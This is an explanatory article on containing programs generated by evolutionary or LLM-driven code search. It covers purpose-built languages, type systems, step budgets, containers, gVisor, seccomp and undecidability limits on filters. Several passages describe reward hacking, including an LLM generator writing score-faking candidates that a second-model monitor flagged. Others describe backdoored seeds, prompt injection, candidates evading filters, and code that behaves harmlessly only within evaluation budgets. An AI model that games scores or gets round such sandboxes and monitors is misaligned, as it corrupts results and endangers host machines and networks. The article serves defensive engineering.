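# Sandboxing programs produced by evolutionary or LLM-driven code search

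## Why programs found by search must be contained, and how

Code search produces software by automatically generating many programs, running and scoring each one, and building new programs from those that scored best. A genetic algorithm changes instructions at random, while a large language model (LLM) writes altered versions of existing programs, as in Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Both kinds of search run a great deal of code that no person has read, so their developers run it inside a sandbox, meaning any arrangement that limits what a program can read, change, use up or contact.

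A candidate is a program that the search has produced but not yet scored. The evaluator is the trusted code that runs a candidate and computes its score. The host is the machine and the process outside the sandbox, which a candidate must not affect. An escape occurs when a candidate affects the host or the network in a way the sandbox was meant to prevent.

### The search loop

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides an LLM-driven search into five stages. The system picks one or more parent programs from a database, favouring those with high scores. It assembles a prompt from the parent's source code, a problem description and a request for improvement. The LLM replies with a change to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program and computes a score. The system then adds the program and its score to the database,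 and repeats these stages hundreds or thousands of times.

A genetic algorithm follows much the same loop without an LLM. In *AI Programmer*, Becker and Gottschlich (2017) represented each program as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and decoded each number into one of eight instructions. To evolve a program that prints "Hello World", they gave each of the eleven characters a score of 256 minus its distance from the correct character, for a maximum total of 2,816. A program that prints "Hellp World" scores 2,815, so it is far more likely to produce offspring than one that prints random characters. The offspring inherit some of its instructions, with a few random changes.

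The evaluator has to run each candidate to score it, because the score measures how the program behaves. Changing one instruction can turn a program that prints a greeting into one that loops for ever. Most of Becker and Gottschlich's first-generation programs failed as soon as they ran, and others never stopped. There are also too many candidates for people to realistically read them all first. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' tests, OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, produced an average of 1,671 candidates per run, and 4,239 with a larger budget. Becker and Gottschlich say genetic search can generate anywhere from dozens to millions of programs before one scores well enough.

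### Accident, selection and intent

A candidate program can do damage by accident. Becker and Gottschlich imagine a random program that uses disk instructions to overwrite system files, leaving the machine inoperable, or network instructions to flood a network or copy itself from machine to machine. Crude limits work well against accidents because nothing is steering the program around them. The designer can leave out file and network instructions, cap memory and time, and run everything on a disposable machine. Becker and Gottschlich's interpreter also counts the instructions a program executes and stops it at a fixed maximum.

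Harmful behaviour that raises the score is harder to deal with, because selection copies it into later candidates. Becker and Gottschlich saw a mild form of this in the endless loops of their early generations, which they attributed to the algorithm maximising the score at the expense of running time. They could discourage the loops with a penalty in the score. Reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the intended task, is more serious. Limiting memory or time does little to prevent it, since a false score may take no more of either to produce than a legitimate one. The designer has to stop candidates from tampering with the score, or detect false scores before the candidates that produced them become parents. Selection also favours candidates that evade filters. If a filter blocks nine ways of doing something that raises the score but misses a tenth, candidates that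 use the tenth survive and are copied.

Generated code can also be harmful by design. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen: a developer may deliberately train a model to insert malicious code, or an attacker may slip instructions into the text the model reads (prompt injection). *TurboEvolve* (2026) adds a risk specific to evolutionary search, which sometimes starts from a pool of existing programs. If one of those seeds carries a backdoor, the search may spread or even refine it. A capable model that pursues a goal of its own is also a deliberate threat, since it can plan several steps and probe for weaknesses. To guard against deliberate harm, the designer has to treat every candidate as hostile, with no network access, no passwords or keys within reach, and more than one layer of isolation so that a single bug is not enough to escape.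 For borrowed seeds, *TurboEvolve* recommends checks on where the code came from, security scans and, in safety-critical settings, human review.

In LLM-driven search, reward hacks can come from the model writing the code as well as from selection. Ishibashi and colleagues had a second model inspect every scored candidate for such hacks. It flagged between 8 and 17 percent of the candidates written by the stronger of two generator models, and none of those written by the weaker. The system barred flagged programs from becoming parents, so few of these hacks could have been inherited, and the stronger model was apparently writing new ones. The evidence is thin, since the test covered one task with two runs per setting, but it suggests that removing bad parents will not be enough when the generator is capable.

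### What there is to protect

Containment must protect the host, including its files, its credentials and its capacity to do other work. It must also protect machines on the outside network, because wiping the host afterwards does not undo an attack that a candidate program has already made on them. The score needs protection too, because a false score wastes the run or, if nobody notices, puts a worthless program into use.

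Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 tests of what untrusted code can do. Nineteen try to read information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, 8 try to contact outside systems over the network, and 7 try dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. They ran the tests on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems that runs untrusted code in restricted containers. Dyff blocked all the network tests and dangerous operations, but the code could still read environment variables that included keys and network addresses. For the riskiest tests, the researchers checked permissions instead of attempting the damage, so some of the blocking is inferred. On an ordinary research laptop, the network tests and the shutdown test succeeded.

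None of the 51 tests concerns the score, so an evaluator could block all of them and still leave the expected answers in a file that the candidate can open.

### The arithmetic of scale

A small risk per candidate adds up over a long run. If each candidate does damage with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates does damage is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 100,000, that chance is about 1.7 percent for a run of 1,671 candidates and 63 percent for a run of 100,000, and a run of a million is almost certain to do some damage. Keeping the risk for a run of 100,000 down to 1 percent requires a *p* of about one in ten million.

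Assuming that candidates are independent can underestimate the risk, because selection can raise the rate at which harmful candidates appear. Clustering alone, at the same average rate, would make a first harmful candidate less likely. Suppose some harm requires two changes to the code, each of which appears in one candidate in 1,000. If draws are independent, both changes appear together in one candidate in a million, so a run of 100,000 candidates has roughly a 10 percent chance of producing the combination. But if the first change raises the score on its own, the search will probably find it within a few thousand candidates and spread it through the population. About one new candidate in 1,000 will then add the second change, so the combination is close to certain to appear long before the run ends.

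Search also spreads behaviour that raises a program's score. OpenEvolve and the system of Ishibashi and colleagues divide the population into five groups, or islands, of at most five programs each, and draw 70 percent of parents from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program. A candidate that falsifies its score can therefore become the parent of about 70 percent of the next candidates on its island, and the search copies the leading programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 candidates.

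Selection eliminates candidates whose harmful behavior lowers their score, such as those that crash their own evaluation, but only after they have run. By then, they may already have deleted files.

### The means of containment

A purpose-built language can keep candidate programs from doing harm by leaving out the instructions they would need. Becker and Gottschlich's language has eight instructions, which move a pointer along a strip of memory, change the byte it points to, read or print a byte, and loop, so no program written in it can open a file.

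A filtered subset is a general-purpose language, usually Python, with the parts its designers think harmful blocked. *EVE* (2026) is a loop in which models that handle images improve by generating and running code. It prohibits network access, calls to other programs and Python's random-number module, limits code to 2,000 characters, and stops each run after five seconds. The ban on random numbers is meant to make the same code always give the same result, which protects the score but not the host.

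A verifier goes further than a text filter, admitting a program only if it can prove that stated properties hold in every possible run.

Process isolation restricts the process that runs a program, for example with containers or gVisor, and leaves the program's text unchanged. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) intercepts each system call, a request to the operating system's kernel, and checks it against an allow-list of permitted calls. The list has 78 calls for C and C++ programs and 312 for Python, whose interpreter needs many more to run. Even widely used tools vary considerably in how much they sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found serious investment in operating-system sandboxing in Codex, an optional sandbox in Claude Code, and none in Mistral Vibe.

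Lastly, a separate scorer computes or checks the score somewhere the candidate cannot reach. Ishibashi and colleagues, for example, used a second model to inspect candidates.

### How permitted operations combine

An allow-list invites the thought that if each operation on it is harmless, then any program made of those operations is harmless too. This does not follow. Let *A* be the set of permitted operations, let cl(*A*), the closure of *A*, be everything that programs built from *A* can bring about, and let *F* be the set of forbidden effects. The arrangement is safe when cl(*A*) and *F* have no member in common:

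cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

Checking the operations one at a time shows only that no operation in *A* can produce a forbidden effect by itself, that is, cl({*a*}) ∩ *F* = ∅ for each *a* in *A*. A sequence of individually permitted operations can still have a joint effect in *F*, and such a sequence is called an unsafe combination.

Suppose that *A* contains two operations, reading a private file and sending a message to an outside address, and that *F* contains one effect, disclosing the file. Neither operation can disclose the file on its own, but a program with both can read the file and then send its contents. Sending first and reading afterwards would be harmless, but cl(*A*) covers every program that the operations allow, so one harmful order is enough to make the combination unsafe.

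Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with an example of the same size, in which two capabilities together produce a forbidden effect under a single rule. Removing operations from a safe set always leaves a safe set, but joining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) reaches the same result for the add-on skills of AI agents, where vetting each skill alone cannot reveal what a pair will do. Spera claims the first formal proof for AI systems assembled from capabilities, but acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. Spera's paper is a single-author company preprint, and the author has a provisional patent on the method, but the proof has only three elements and can be checked by hand.

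Checking combinations of system calls as well is hard. The 312 calls that *Klear-CodeTest* permits to Python make 48,516 pairs and about five million triples, and a harmful action may need four calls together. Spera's fast algorithm computes the closure without checking every combination, but it needs a complete list of rules of the form "these capabilities together yield that one". Somebody could write such a list for a travel-booking service, but nobody has one for a programming language with loops and memory, and the difficulty is not just a matter of effort. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) modelled how users and programs pass access rights to one another, and proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given party could obtain a given right, although algorithms can do so in restricted versions of the model.

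When a program can both read protected data and send output, the usual fix is to remove one of those abilities. In code search, the designer can't always choose which one, because a candidate has to return an answer to the evaluator. If the candidate can also read the file of expected answers, the designer has to remove that file from the sandbox.

### What no filter can decide

No procedure can inspect arbitrary candidate programs before they run and refuse exactly the harmful ones. This follows from a more general result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The result covers any property that depends only on what programs do, not on how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always correctly determine whether it has such a property.

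No filter can correctly decide for every program whether running it would leak a private file, because such a filter would solve the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do this in every case. For any program *P*, we can build a program *T* that first simulates *P* with no outside effects and then sends out the private file. *T* leaks the file if *P* stops and is harmless if *P* runs forever, so a filter that could always tell whether *T* is harmful could also tell whether *P* stops.

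A filter that always gives an answer must refuse some harmless programs or admit some harmful ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) works out what this means for AI agents that run code, and most of it also applies to candidate programs. A finite deny-list, which refuses only the programs on it, always misses some harmful programs, because any harmful program has infinitely many rewrites that behave the same way. An allow-list of approved programs does no better if one of them is a general interpreter, since the harmful program can then be given to the interpreter as input. Limits on time and memory make it decidable in principle whether a program is harmful, but deciding can take an enormous amount of computation. A checker that can only observe an agent's choices may have to try every possible state of the agent's memory, and a memory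 of ten decimal digits has ten billion states.

In a code search, rejecting a harmless program does less damage than running a dangerous one, because the search discards most candidates anyway and can always generate more. However, a strict filter may reject the best programs along with the dangerous ones. Verifiers are explicitly designed to make this trade-off.

Rice's theorem also leaves room for two approaches that do not depend on predicting a program's behaviour from its text. The first is to choose a language in which the harm cannot occur. Becker and Gottschlich's eight-instruction language can express any computation, but no program run in their interpreter can open a file, so no filter has to check for it. The second is to run the candidate and block a forbidden operation when the candidate attempts it. This works when the harm lies in a single operation. To prevent a program from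 reading a file and then sending out its contents, the sandbox must either block all sending or track what the program has read.

Limits that apply only during the search can hide a program's harmful behavior. Franco and Gershenson describe a slow copy of a harmful program, which wastes a fixed number of steps before doing what the original does. A step budget of that size stops the copy before it reaches the harmful part, so it looks like any other program that runs out of time. A candidate could also return a good answer within its budget on every test input and run the slow part only on an input that the evaluator never tries. Its score would be valid and it would do no damage in the sandbox, but it could do harm once someone runs it outside the search without the budget.

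## Tierra and genetic programming: languages made for evolved programs

Before LLMs could write code, researchers mostly evolved programs in languages they invented for the purpose. A random change to ordinary machine code or Python nearly always produces a program that fails at once. A purpose-built language can guarantee that every altered program still runs, and it can also leave out dangerous instructions.

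### Tierra's virtual computer

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware around 1990, is a simulated computer whose memory fills with programs that copy themselves. Some copies contain errors, and the programs that copy themselves most often become the most common, without any evaluator or score.

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gives safety as the most urgent reason for simulating the computer. Programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses or worms, and their changing code would make them hard to eradicate. Programs that ran only on a virtual computer would be "nothing more than data" to the real one, and so no more of a threat than a word processor's text file.

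The comparison is fair, but a text file can do harm if the word processor that opens it has a bug. Tierra's virtual computer is a C program that reads and executes each evolved instruction. If it failed to check an address, an evolved program could write outside the simulated memory and into the simulator's own. Under Ray's argument, users therefore have to trust one program that people can read and test, instead of thousands that nobody has read. That is a large gain, and every interpreter in this section depends on it.

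Tierra's language has 32 instructions, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping any bit turns one valid instruction into another. To keep the set this small, Ray left out numeric operands, the numbers attached to instructions. He contrasts this with the language of Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a shared memory. Some versions of that language have only ten operations, but about 10¹¹ distinct instructions when operands are counted. A Tierran program that needs a number has to build it by flipping and shifting bits. Jumps don't use numeric addresses either. Each jump instruction is followed by a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the simulator searches nearby for the complementary pattern and continues from there. If it finds none, it records an error and ignores the jump.

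In most of Ray's runs, the programs shared a memory of 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own block and to a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and execute any block. The simulator runs each program in short turns on its own processor. When the memory is about 80 percent full, the simulator starts removing programs from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the queue, so faulty programs tend to be removed first, but the others are eventually removed as they age.

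### How parasites evolved

Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its size, reserves a block of memory of that size, and calls a copying procedure in the second half of its code.

A single flipped bit can turn this program into a parasite. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying procedure, and 1110 marks the end of the program. If an error changes the third digit of the first pattern, the start of the copying procedure is marked as the end of the program. The program then calculates its size as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacks the copying procedure but still calls it. If a complete program lies within the search distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the simulator finds the matching pattern there and the offspring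 reproduces by executing that program's code.

The error rates make this mutation likely. Ray's simulator flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so copying errors alone would flip that particular bit about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births. At a little over 800 executed instructions per birth, that is roughly 4 to 10 million instructions. Random bit flips elsewhere in memory would shorten the wait. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million instructions, which took his laptop less than an hour.

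Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite later overcame their resistance. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. A parasite's processor has to execute its host's copying procedure, which normally returns to the parasite's code. In a hyper-parasite, the procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, which replaces the parasite's stored location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and then evolved to depend on one another for reproduction, after which 27-instruction cheats invaded the population.

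No program in Tierra escaped to the real machine, and Ray, who wanted an ecology, expected programs to exploit whatever the simulated operating system allowed. But he did not design parasitism into the system, and no single instruction is parasitic. Parasitism arose because he let programs execute their neighbours' code, in combination with the pattern search and the copying procedure. Write protection kept every program's code intact, but programs could still affect one another's success.

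If Tierra had been a search for the shortest program that copies itself, with all the candidates in one memory, the 45-instruction parasite would have beaten the 80-instruction original, even though it cannot copy itself when alone. An evaluator can avoid this false score by running each candidate in a fresh memory.

### Making every random program runnable

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. In the tree for (*x* + 1) × 3, multiplication is at the root, with the addition and the number 3 below it. To make offspring, the search cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it at a random point in another. Any function may therefore receive input from any other, so the designer has to ensure that every pairing works.

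John Koza, who developed much of genetic programming, named this requirement closure in 1992. It is different from the closure cl(*A*) of a set of permitted operations. Koza's closure requires every function to accept the output of every other, which designers often arrange by having all functions take and return numbers. It also requires that no function fail on any input, so designers replace functions that can fail with protected versions. For example, protected division returns 1 when the divisor is 0, and in a robot-control language, a protected "move forward" does nothing when the robot faces a wall.

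Protected division keeps the search running, but the value it returns for division by 0 has no mathematical meaning. With it, 1/*x* is 1,000 when *x* is 0.001 but 1 when *x* is 0. If no test input makes the divisor 0, the evaluator will never detect this, and anyone who later uses the evolved formula with a divisor of 0 gets a wrong number without an error message. Evolved programs can also use this value to make constants. Dividing *x* by itself gives 1 for every *x*, and subtracting *x* from itself gives 0, so programs can produce both constants even if the designer supplied neither.

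The alternative is to let the error happen, catch it and lower the program's score. The score then reflects more accurately what the program does, but this method works badly when most random programs fail, because nearly all of them get the same low score and selection has little basis for choosing among them.

### Types that rule out nonsense

Forcing everything to be a number is awkward when a problem involves yes-or-no conditions, lists or matrices. Montana (1994), in *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming*, had the designer declare types instead. Each input and constant has a type, and each function has a declared type for every argument and for its result. The rule for a well-typed tree is:

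If *f* takes arguments of types *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ and returns type *T*, then the tree *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) has type *T* when each *t*ᵢ has type *T*ᵢ. Otherwise the tree is ill-typed.

The whole tree must also return the type that the problem calls for. Take three functions:

- GREATER takes two numbers and returns a truth value.
- ADD takes two numbers and returns a number.
- IF takes a truth value and two numbers, and returns a number.

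If *x* and 1 are numbers, IF(GREATER(*x*, 1), *x*, ADD(*x*, 1)) is well typed, but ADD(GREATER(*x*, 1), *x*) isn't because ADD's first argument is a truth value. When the search builds offspring, it replaces a branch only with another of the same type, so it never creates the second tree.

Montana's 1994 version also has generic types, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate IF for every kind of value. It catches errors as the program runs, so functions such as matrix inversion don't need a protected version, even though some matrices have no inverse.

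Types can also help with containment if the designer declares them for that purpose. Suppose the language has a function READ that takes a file and returns text. If no input or constant is a file and no function returns one, no well-typed program can use READ. The designer can check this mechanically by listing the types of the inputs and constants, adding the result type of every function whose argument types are already on the list, and repeating until the list stops growing. Such declarations serve as the complete list of rules that Spera's algorithm needs.

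However, the check can only separate values that have different types. If the language also has a function OPEN that turns any piece of text into a file, the check can't distinguish the name of a harmless file from the name of the file of expected answers, because both are text.

### Push

Push is a typed language that never rejects a program for a type error. Spector, Perry and colleagues say in *Push 3.0 Programming Language Description* (2003) that it is intended mainly for evolutionary systems. *Code Building Genetic Programming* (2020) describes a Push interpreter as keeping a separate stack for each type of value, so whole numbers and decimals in a program go onto different stacks. Each instruction takes its arguments from the appropriate stacks and puts its result on the stack for the result's type.

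An instruction does nothing if there are too few arguments for it on the stacks. For example, a program might consist of the number 2, the number 3.5, an instruction to add two whole numbers, the number 4, and the same instruction again. The interpreter skips the first addition because only the 2 is on the whole-number stack; 3.5 went to a different one. The second addition adds 2 and 4, leaving 6. The program still gets a score even though its first addition did nothing.

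The *Push 2.0 Programming Language Description* calls this property execution safety, meaning that any syntactically correct program should run without crashing or interrupting the program that called it. Execution safety does not guarantee that a program finishes. Push can express any computation, including endless ones, so its interpreter also needs a step budget.

### Fixed operations on fixed memory

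AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, evolved machine-learning algorithms from a fixed list of mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each instruction reads from and writes to numbered slots in a small memory, with separate slots for single numbers, vectors and matrices. The operation determines which kind of slot it uses, so a random change can't pass a matrix to an operation on single numbers. The programs have no instruction for opening files or obtaining more memory.

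Becker and Gottschlich dropped types altogether in AI Programmer, their 2017 system with eight instructions. They argue that types mainly guard against human error and have limited value for a program generator. All data in their language are bytes, and every instruction accepts any byte.

Even a language this small needs an interpreter that checks individual instructions. If an interpreter written in C did not check the memory pointer's position, a program could move the pointer past the end of the program's memory and alter the interpreter's own data, even if the language had no instructions for accessing files or the host. Becker and Gottschlich add protection checks at the instruction level, which they say ordinary interpreters and compilers generally lack. They also let the interpreter simulate slow or risky instructions, such as writing to a disk or using a network, so the evaluator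 can score what a program tried to do without touching the real device.

AI Programmer can also compile a finished program into an ordinary executable file, which runs without the interpreter and its step budget.

*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (Dyachenko, September 2026) adds an LLM to this older style to solve visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A small LLM writes only the first programs for each puzzle, in a language of 41 operations. A genetic algorithm then evolves two populations of 4,000 programs for up to 200 generations, or about 1.6 million programs per puzzle.

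Every program has 20 instructions, each with one operation and five arguments. The programs work on grids of fixed size and 176 numeric registers, and each operation has defined behaviour for every argument it can receive. A mutation can make a program useless but can't cause a missing argument, an unknown variable or a run-time error. Dyachenko chose this format to help the search, but it also confines the programs. With these operations, a candidate could harm the host only through a fault in the interpreter.

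The LLM's programs solved 2 of the first 60 puzzles in the public evaluation set, and evolution solved 4 more. Populations without the LLM's programs solved none, though Dyachenko changed that comparison during development and doesn't treat it as a controlled experiment. Nine programs reproduced every training example, but three of them failed on the test grid. Those three failed because their rules happened to fit the few training examples, not because they had tampered with anything. A restricted language doesn't prevent such accidental fits.

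### LLMs inside a grammar

When an LLM writes code throughout the search, the designer has to make sure its output stays within the language. The simplest way is to check each program and ask the LLM again if it fails. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had LLMs repeatedly alter programs in a small, strongly typed language for moving an agent around a grid. After each change, their system checked the syntax, the types, and whether every operation was on the permitted list. If a program failed, the system gave the model the reason and let it try again, up to five times, before switching to a second model. None of the reported experiments ran out of attempts.

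A constrained decoder can also prevent the model from writing an invalid program at all. An LLM produces text piece by piece, and the decoder excludes any piece that would break the rules. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applies this to types by checking whether the unfinished program could still become well-typed. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits the model to names that exist where the program will run, such as the columns of a given database or the functions of a given library. This is meant to stop models from inventing functions, but it would also suit containment, since a designer could leave dangerous functions off the list.

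A constrained decoder is a weak barrier by itself because it restricts only the text it generates. It does not restrict borrowed seed programs or programs that a genetic algorithm splices together from two parents. The evaluator should therefore check every candidate before running it.

Grammar-based search puts the restriction in a better place, the grammar itself, which lists the ways to fill each gap in an unfinished program. The search can build only what the grammar allows. In *Narcissus* (2026), an LLM proposes some programs before the search begins, and these influence which options the search tries first. Every rule remains reachable, so bad proposals can delay a solution but can't prevent the search from reaching it. Even a malicious model could not add an operation to the language, though it could still steer the search towards an unsafe combination that the grammar already allowed.

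The grammar can also generate programs in an existing language. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) evolves sequences of edits to LLM prompts, using a grammar that generates executable Python. The grammar allows only the editing operations it lists, so the search uses a tiny part of what Python can do.

### Forty squarings

Types and operation lists say what kinds of thing a program can do. They say nothing about how much of it. Imagine a language with only whole numbers of any size and one operation, multiplication, which takes two whole numbers and returns a third. It has no files, no network and no loops. A program starts with 2 and multiplies the result by itself 40 times:

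2 → 4 → 16 → 256 → 65,536 → …

Starting from 2, *k* squarings produce 2 to the power 2ᵏ, which takes 2ᵏ + 1 bits to store. That is about 131 kilobytes after 20 squarings and 134 megabytes after 30. After 40 it is about 137 gigabytes, which would exhaust the memory of most machines.

Every step is on the permitted list and well typed. The harm comes entirely from the sequence, which repeats a single operation. Limiting the length of the program's text helps little, because 40 squarings fit in a few hundred characters. An ordinary step budget doesn't help either, since the program takes only 40 steps. If the score rewards large outputs, selection will push candidates toward more squarings, because each extra one raises the score by itself.

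The step budget is flawed because it counts multiplying two single digits as one step, the same as multiplying two 69-gigabyte numbers. Becker and Gottschlich's instruction limit avoids this problem because each instruction handles at most one byte of data. In a language with larger values, the designer has several ways to make the step count reflect the computing resources used.

| Limit | Effect on the 40 squarings |
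|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, with every multiplication counting as one | None; the program needs 137 gigabytes |
| Numbers of 64 bits that wrap round when they overflow | The 6th squaring gives 0, as does every later one |
| At most one million bits per number | The interpreter stops the program at the 20th squaring |
| One million units, with each multiplication costing the product of its operands' lengths in 64-bit words | The interpreter stops the program at the 17th squaring |

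Fixed-width numbers are the simplest way to stop numbers from growing without limit, and they make every multiplication take about the same time. But when a result overflows, the program continues with a wrong answer instead of stopping, and tasks that need large exact numbers become impossible. Fixed-width numbers also don't limit the length of lists. If the language can join two lists, a program can start with a one-element list and double it 40 times by joining it to itself, producing about a trillion elements. AutoML-Zero and Dyachenko's system avoid this by fixing the size of the whole memory.

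A size cap allows large numbers up to a chosen limit. The interpreter has to check the cap before it multiplies, because producing the result already uses the memory. This is easy for multiplication, since the product is never longer than the two operands combined. Every other operation that can enlarge a value, such as raising to a power or repeating a string, needs its own rule, and if one is missing, a program could still exhaust memory. The cap also doesn't limit how many numbers a program creates, and a million numbers of a million bits each would take 125 gigabytes. Combining a million-bit cap with a budget of 1,000 steps keeps the total to about 125 megabytes.

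Charging by operand size serves the purpose of both limits. In this one-operation language, a program with a budget of one million units can write at most about 16 megabytes of numbers in total, and its running time is roughly proportional to the units it uses. The charges are difficult to set because they have to match the resources each operation uses on the host. A program made of undercharged operations can still overwhelm the machine.

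Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants' computers all run the same programs, combines several of these measures. According to the *Ethereum VM (EVM) Opcodes and Instruction Reference*, its virtual machine works on 256-bit words and charges 3 units for an addition and 5 for a multiplication. These flat charges are reasonable because the words have a fixed size. Operations that take more work for some arguments than for others can have a variable charge.

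A memory limit on the whole process would also stop the 40 squarings, no matter what the interpreter had missed, but the operating system might kill the evaluator along with the candidate.

### The price of a small language

A search can find only programs that its language can express. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, applied to *x* and a few constants, can approximate the exponential function but never equal it. In Dyachenko's work on puzzles, when the best score in a run stayed low and flat, the likely explanation was that the 41 operations could not express the rule. The designer has to guess which operations a solution will need, and for an unsolved problem that can mean knowing much of the answer already.

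A language that can express any computation in principle may still be impractical. In Becker and Gottschlich's language, even printing a greeting takes a long string of increments and pointer moves, and anything like a modern sorting routine would be far too long for random changes to find. More powerful operations make programs shorter, but they also give the designer more combinations to consider.

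LLMs weakened the case for languages made for evolved programs. Ray objected that almost no random change to a program in a real machine language leaves it working, and Dyachenko makes much the same point about Python. LLMs don't change programs at random, though, and Gurkan and colleagues note that they often produce coherent alterations that work directly in modern programming languages. They are also better at widely used languages than at invented ones, where, according to *Decode-Time Grammars*, their output remains brittle.

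Small languages may make LLMs more likely to repeat program structures. In 87 percent of Gurkan and colleagues' experimental chains, more than 93 percent of the LLM's changes returned to a structure that had already appeared. Conventional random mutation in the same language did not show this pattern. Gurkan and colleagues did not test a general-purpose language, so the small language may be part of the cause. The experiment also had no selection, which could have moved the programs toward other structures.

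*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) compared LLMs with a genetic system that evolves Push programs and found no clear winner, so the older methods are not obsolete. But *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes code-writing LLMs as an alternative to inventing a language for each application.

Most of these languages were small because random mutation required it, and their safety was largely a by-product. That requirement disappeared once LLMs could alter Python without breaking it. Python programs can open files, start other programs and use the network, so developers who moved to Python had to rely on containment outside the language.

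## The Codex sandbox: any generated program, run behind isolation

Instead of restricting programs to a small language, a system can let them contain anything and confine the process that runs them. OpenAI did this in 2021 with Codex, a version of its GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub. (OpenAI has since given the same name to a coding agent.) *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests that call a function on chosen inputs and check what it returns. The researchers generated 200 programs per problem, so one pass through the set required running 32,800 programs that nobody had read.

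Running many programs for each problem let Codex solve more of them. It solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 percent with 100 attempts, where one correct program was enough. Codex did not generate new programs from the best ones, so this was not a full code search, and selection could not spread a harmful trait. But the evaluator still had to run untrusted programs to test them, as it would in a search.

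### Four goals and two barriers

Chen and colleagues expected both accidental and deliberate harm, because generated programs are often wrong and the public code on GitHub includes malware. The sandbox had to keep a program from modifying the host or network, gaining persistent access to either, reaching sensitive resources, or sending data out.

None of the four goals is to protect the score. If the unit tests run in the same process as the candidate program, the program can tamper with them without violating any of the four.

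OpenAI's training machines ran on Kubernetes, which schedules containers across many computers, so the sandbox had to work with containers. Container runtimes such as Docker can share the host's resources with the program inside, and a malicious program could use them to compromise the host. Chen and colleagues therefore chose gVisor, which emulates those resources, as the main protection for the host. To protect other machines on the network, they added firewall rules built on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. The rules blocked every connection in or out except those needed to control the experiment.

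### System calls and containers

A program can do arithmetic and change its own memory without the kernel's help, but it has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or send a message over the network. It puts the call's number and arguments where the kernel expects them and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to a privileged mode, and the kernel checks the permissions of the user who owns the process, does the work and returns a result.

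A candidate program run as an ordinary process shares the host's kernel, files and network. It has all the rights of the user who started it, so it can do harm without exploiting a bug. If a researcher's account can read a private key, so can the candidate. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for access that a program has just by running. Rabin and colleagues report anecdotally that some researchers run generated code on personal laptops with few or no protections.

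Linux namespaces limit what a process can see. The kernel keeps separate lists of processes, file systems, network interfaces and users for different namespaces, and a process sees only the lists for its own. For example, a candidate program in a new network namespace with no outside connection cannot reach other machines. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes can use. A container is essentially one or more ordinary processes with both kinds of restriction.

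A memory limit of this kind would stop the 40 squarings. If the evaluator runs outside the candidate's control group, the kernel can kill the candidate without killing the evaluator.

The evaluator should limit both processor time and elapsed time. A limit on processor time stops an endless loop but not a sleeping program, which uses almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time stops both. Each limit should apply to the candidate and all its child processes together, since the candidate could otherwise divide its work among them. Time limits are less repeatable than step budgets. The same program takes longer on a busy machine, so a candidate near the limit may get a score on one run and fail on the next.

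Even with all these limits, a container shares the host kernel, so one exploitable bug in any part of the kernel that the candidate can reach is enough for it to escape. A careless setting, such as giving the container write access to a sensitive host directory, is also enough. Elevated privileges make such mistakes more dangerous, and Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76 percent of Docker containers ran with them.

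### Filters on system calls

Seccomp limits how much of the kernel a process can reach. The evaluator installs a filter before running the candidate, and the kernel runs that filter on every system call. The filter checks the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, then allows the call, returns an error or kills the process. It can't read memory that an argument points to, so it can detect that a program is opening a file but not which file.

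Landlock, another Linux feature, covers part of that gap. A process declares which directories it still needs to read or write, and the kernel blocks it and its child processes from accessing the rest. A process can add restrictions of either kind later, but it can't remove those already in force.

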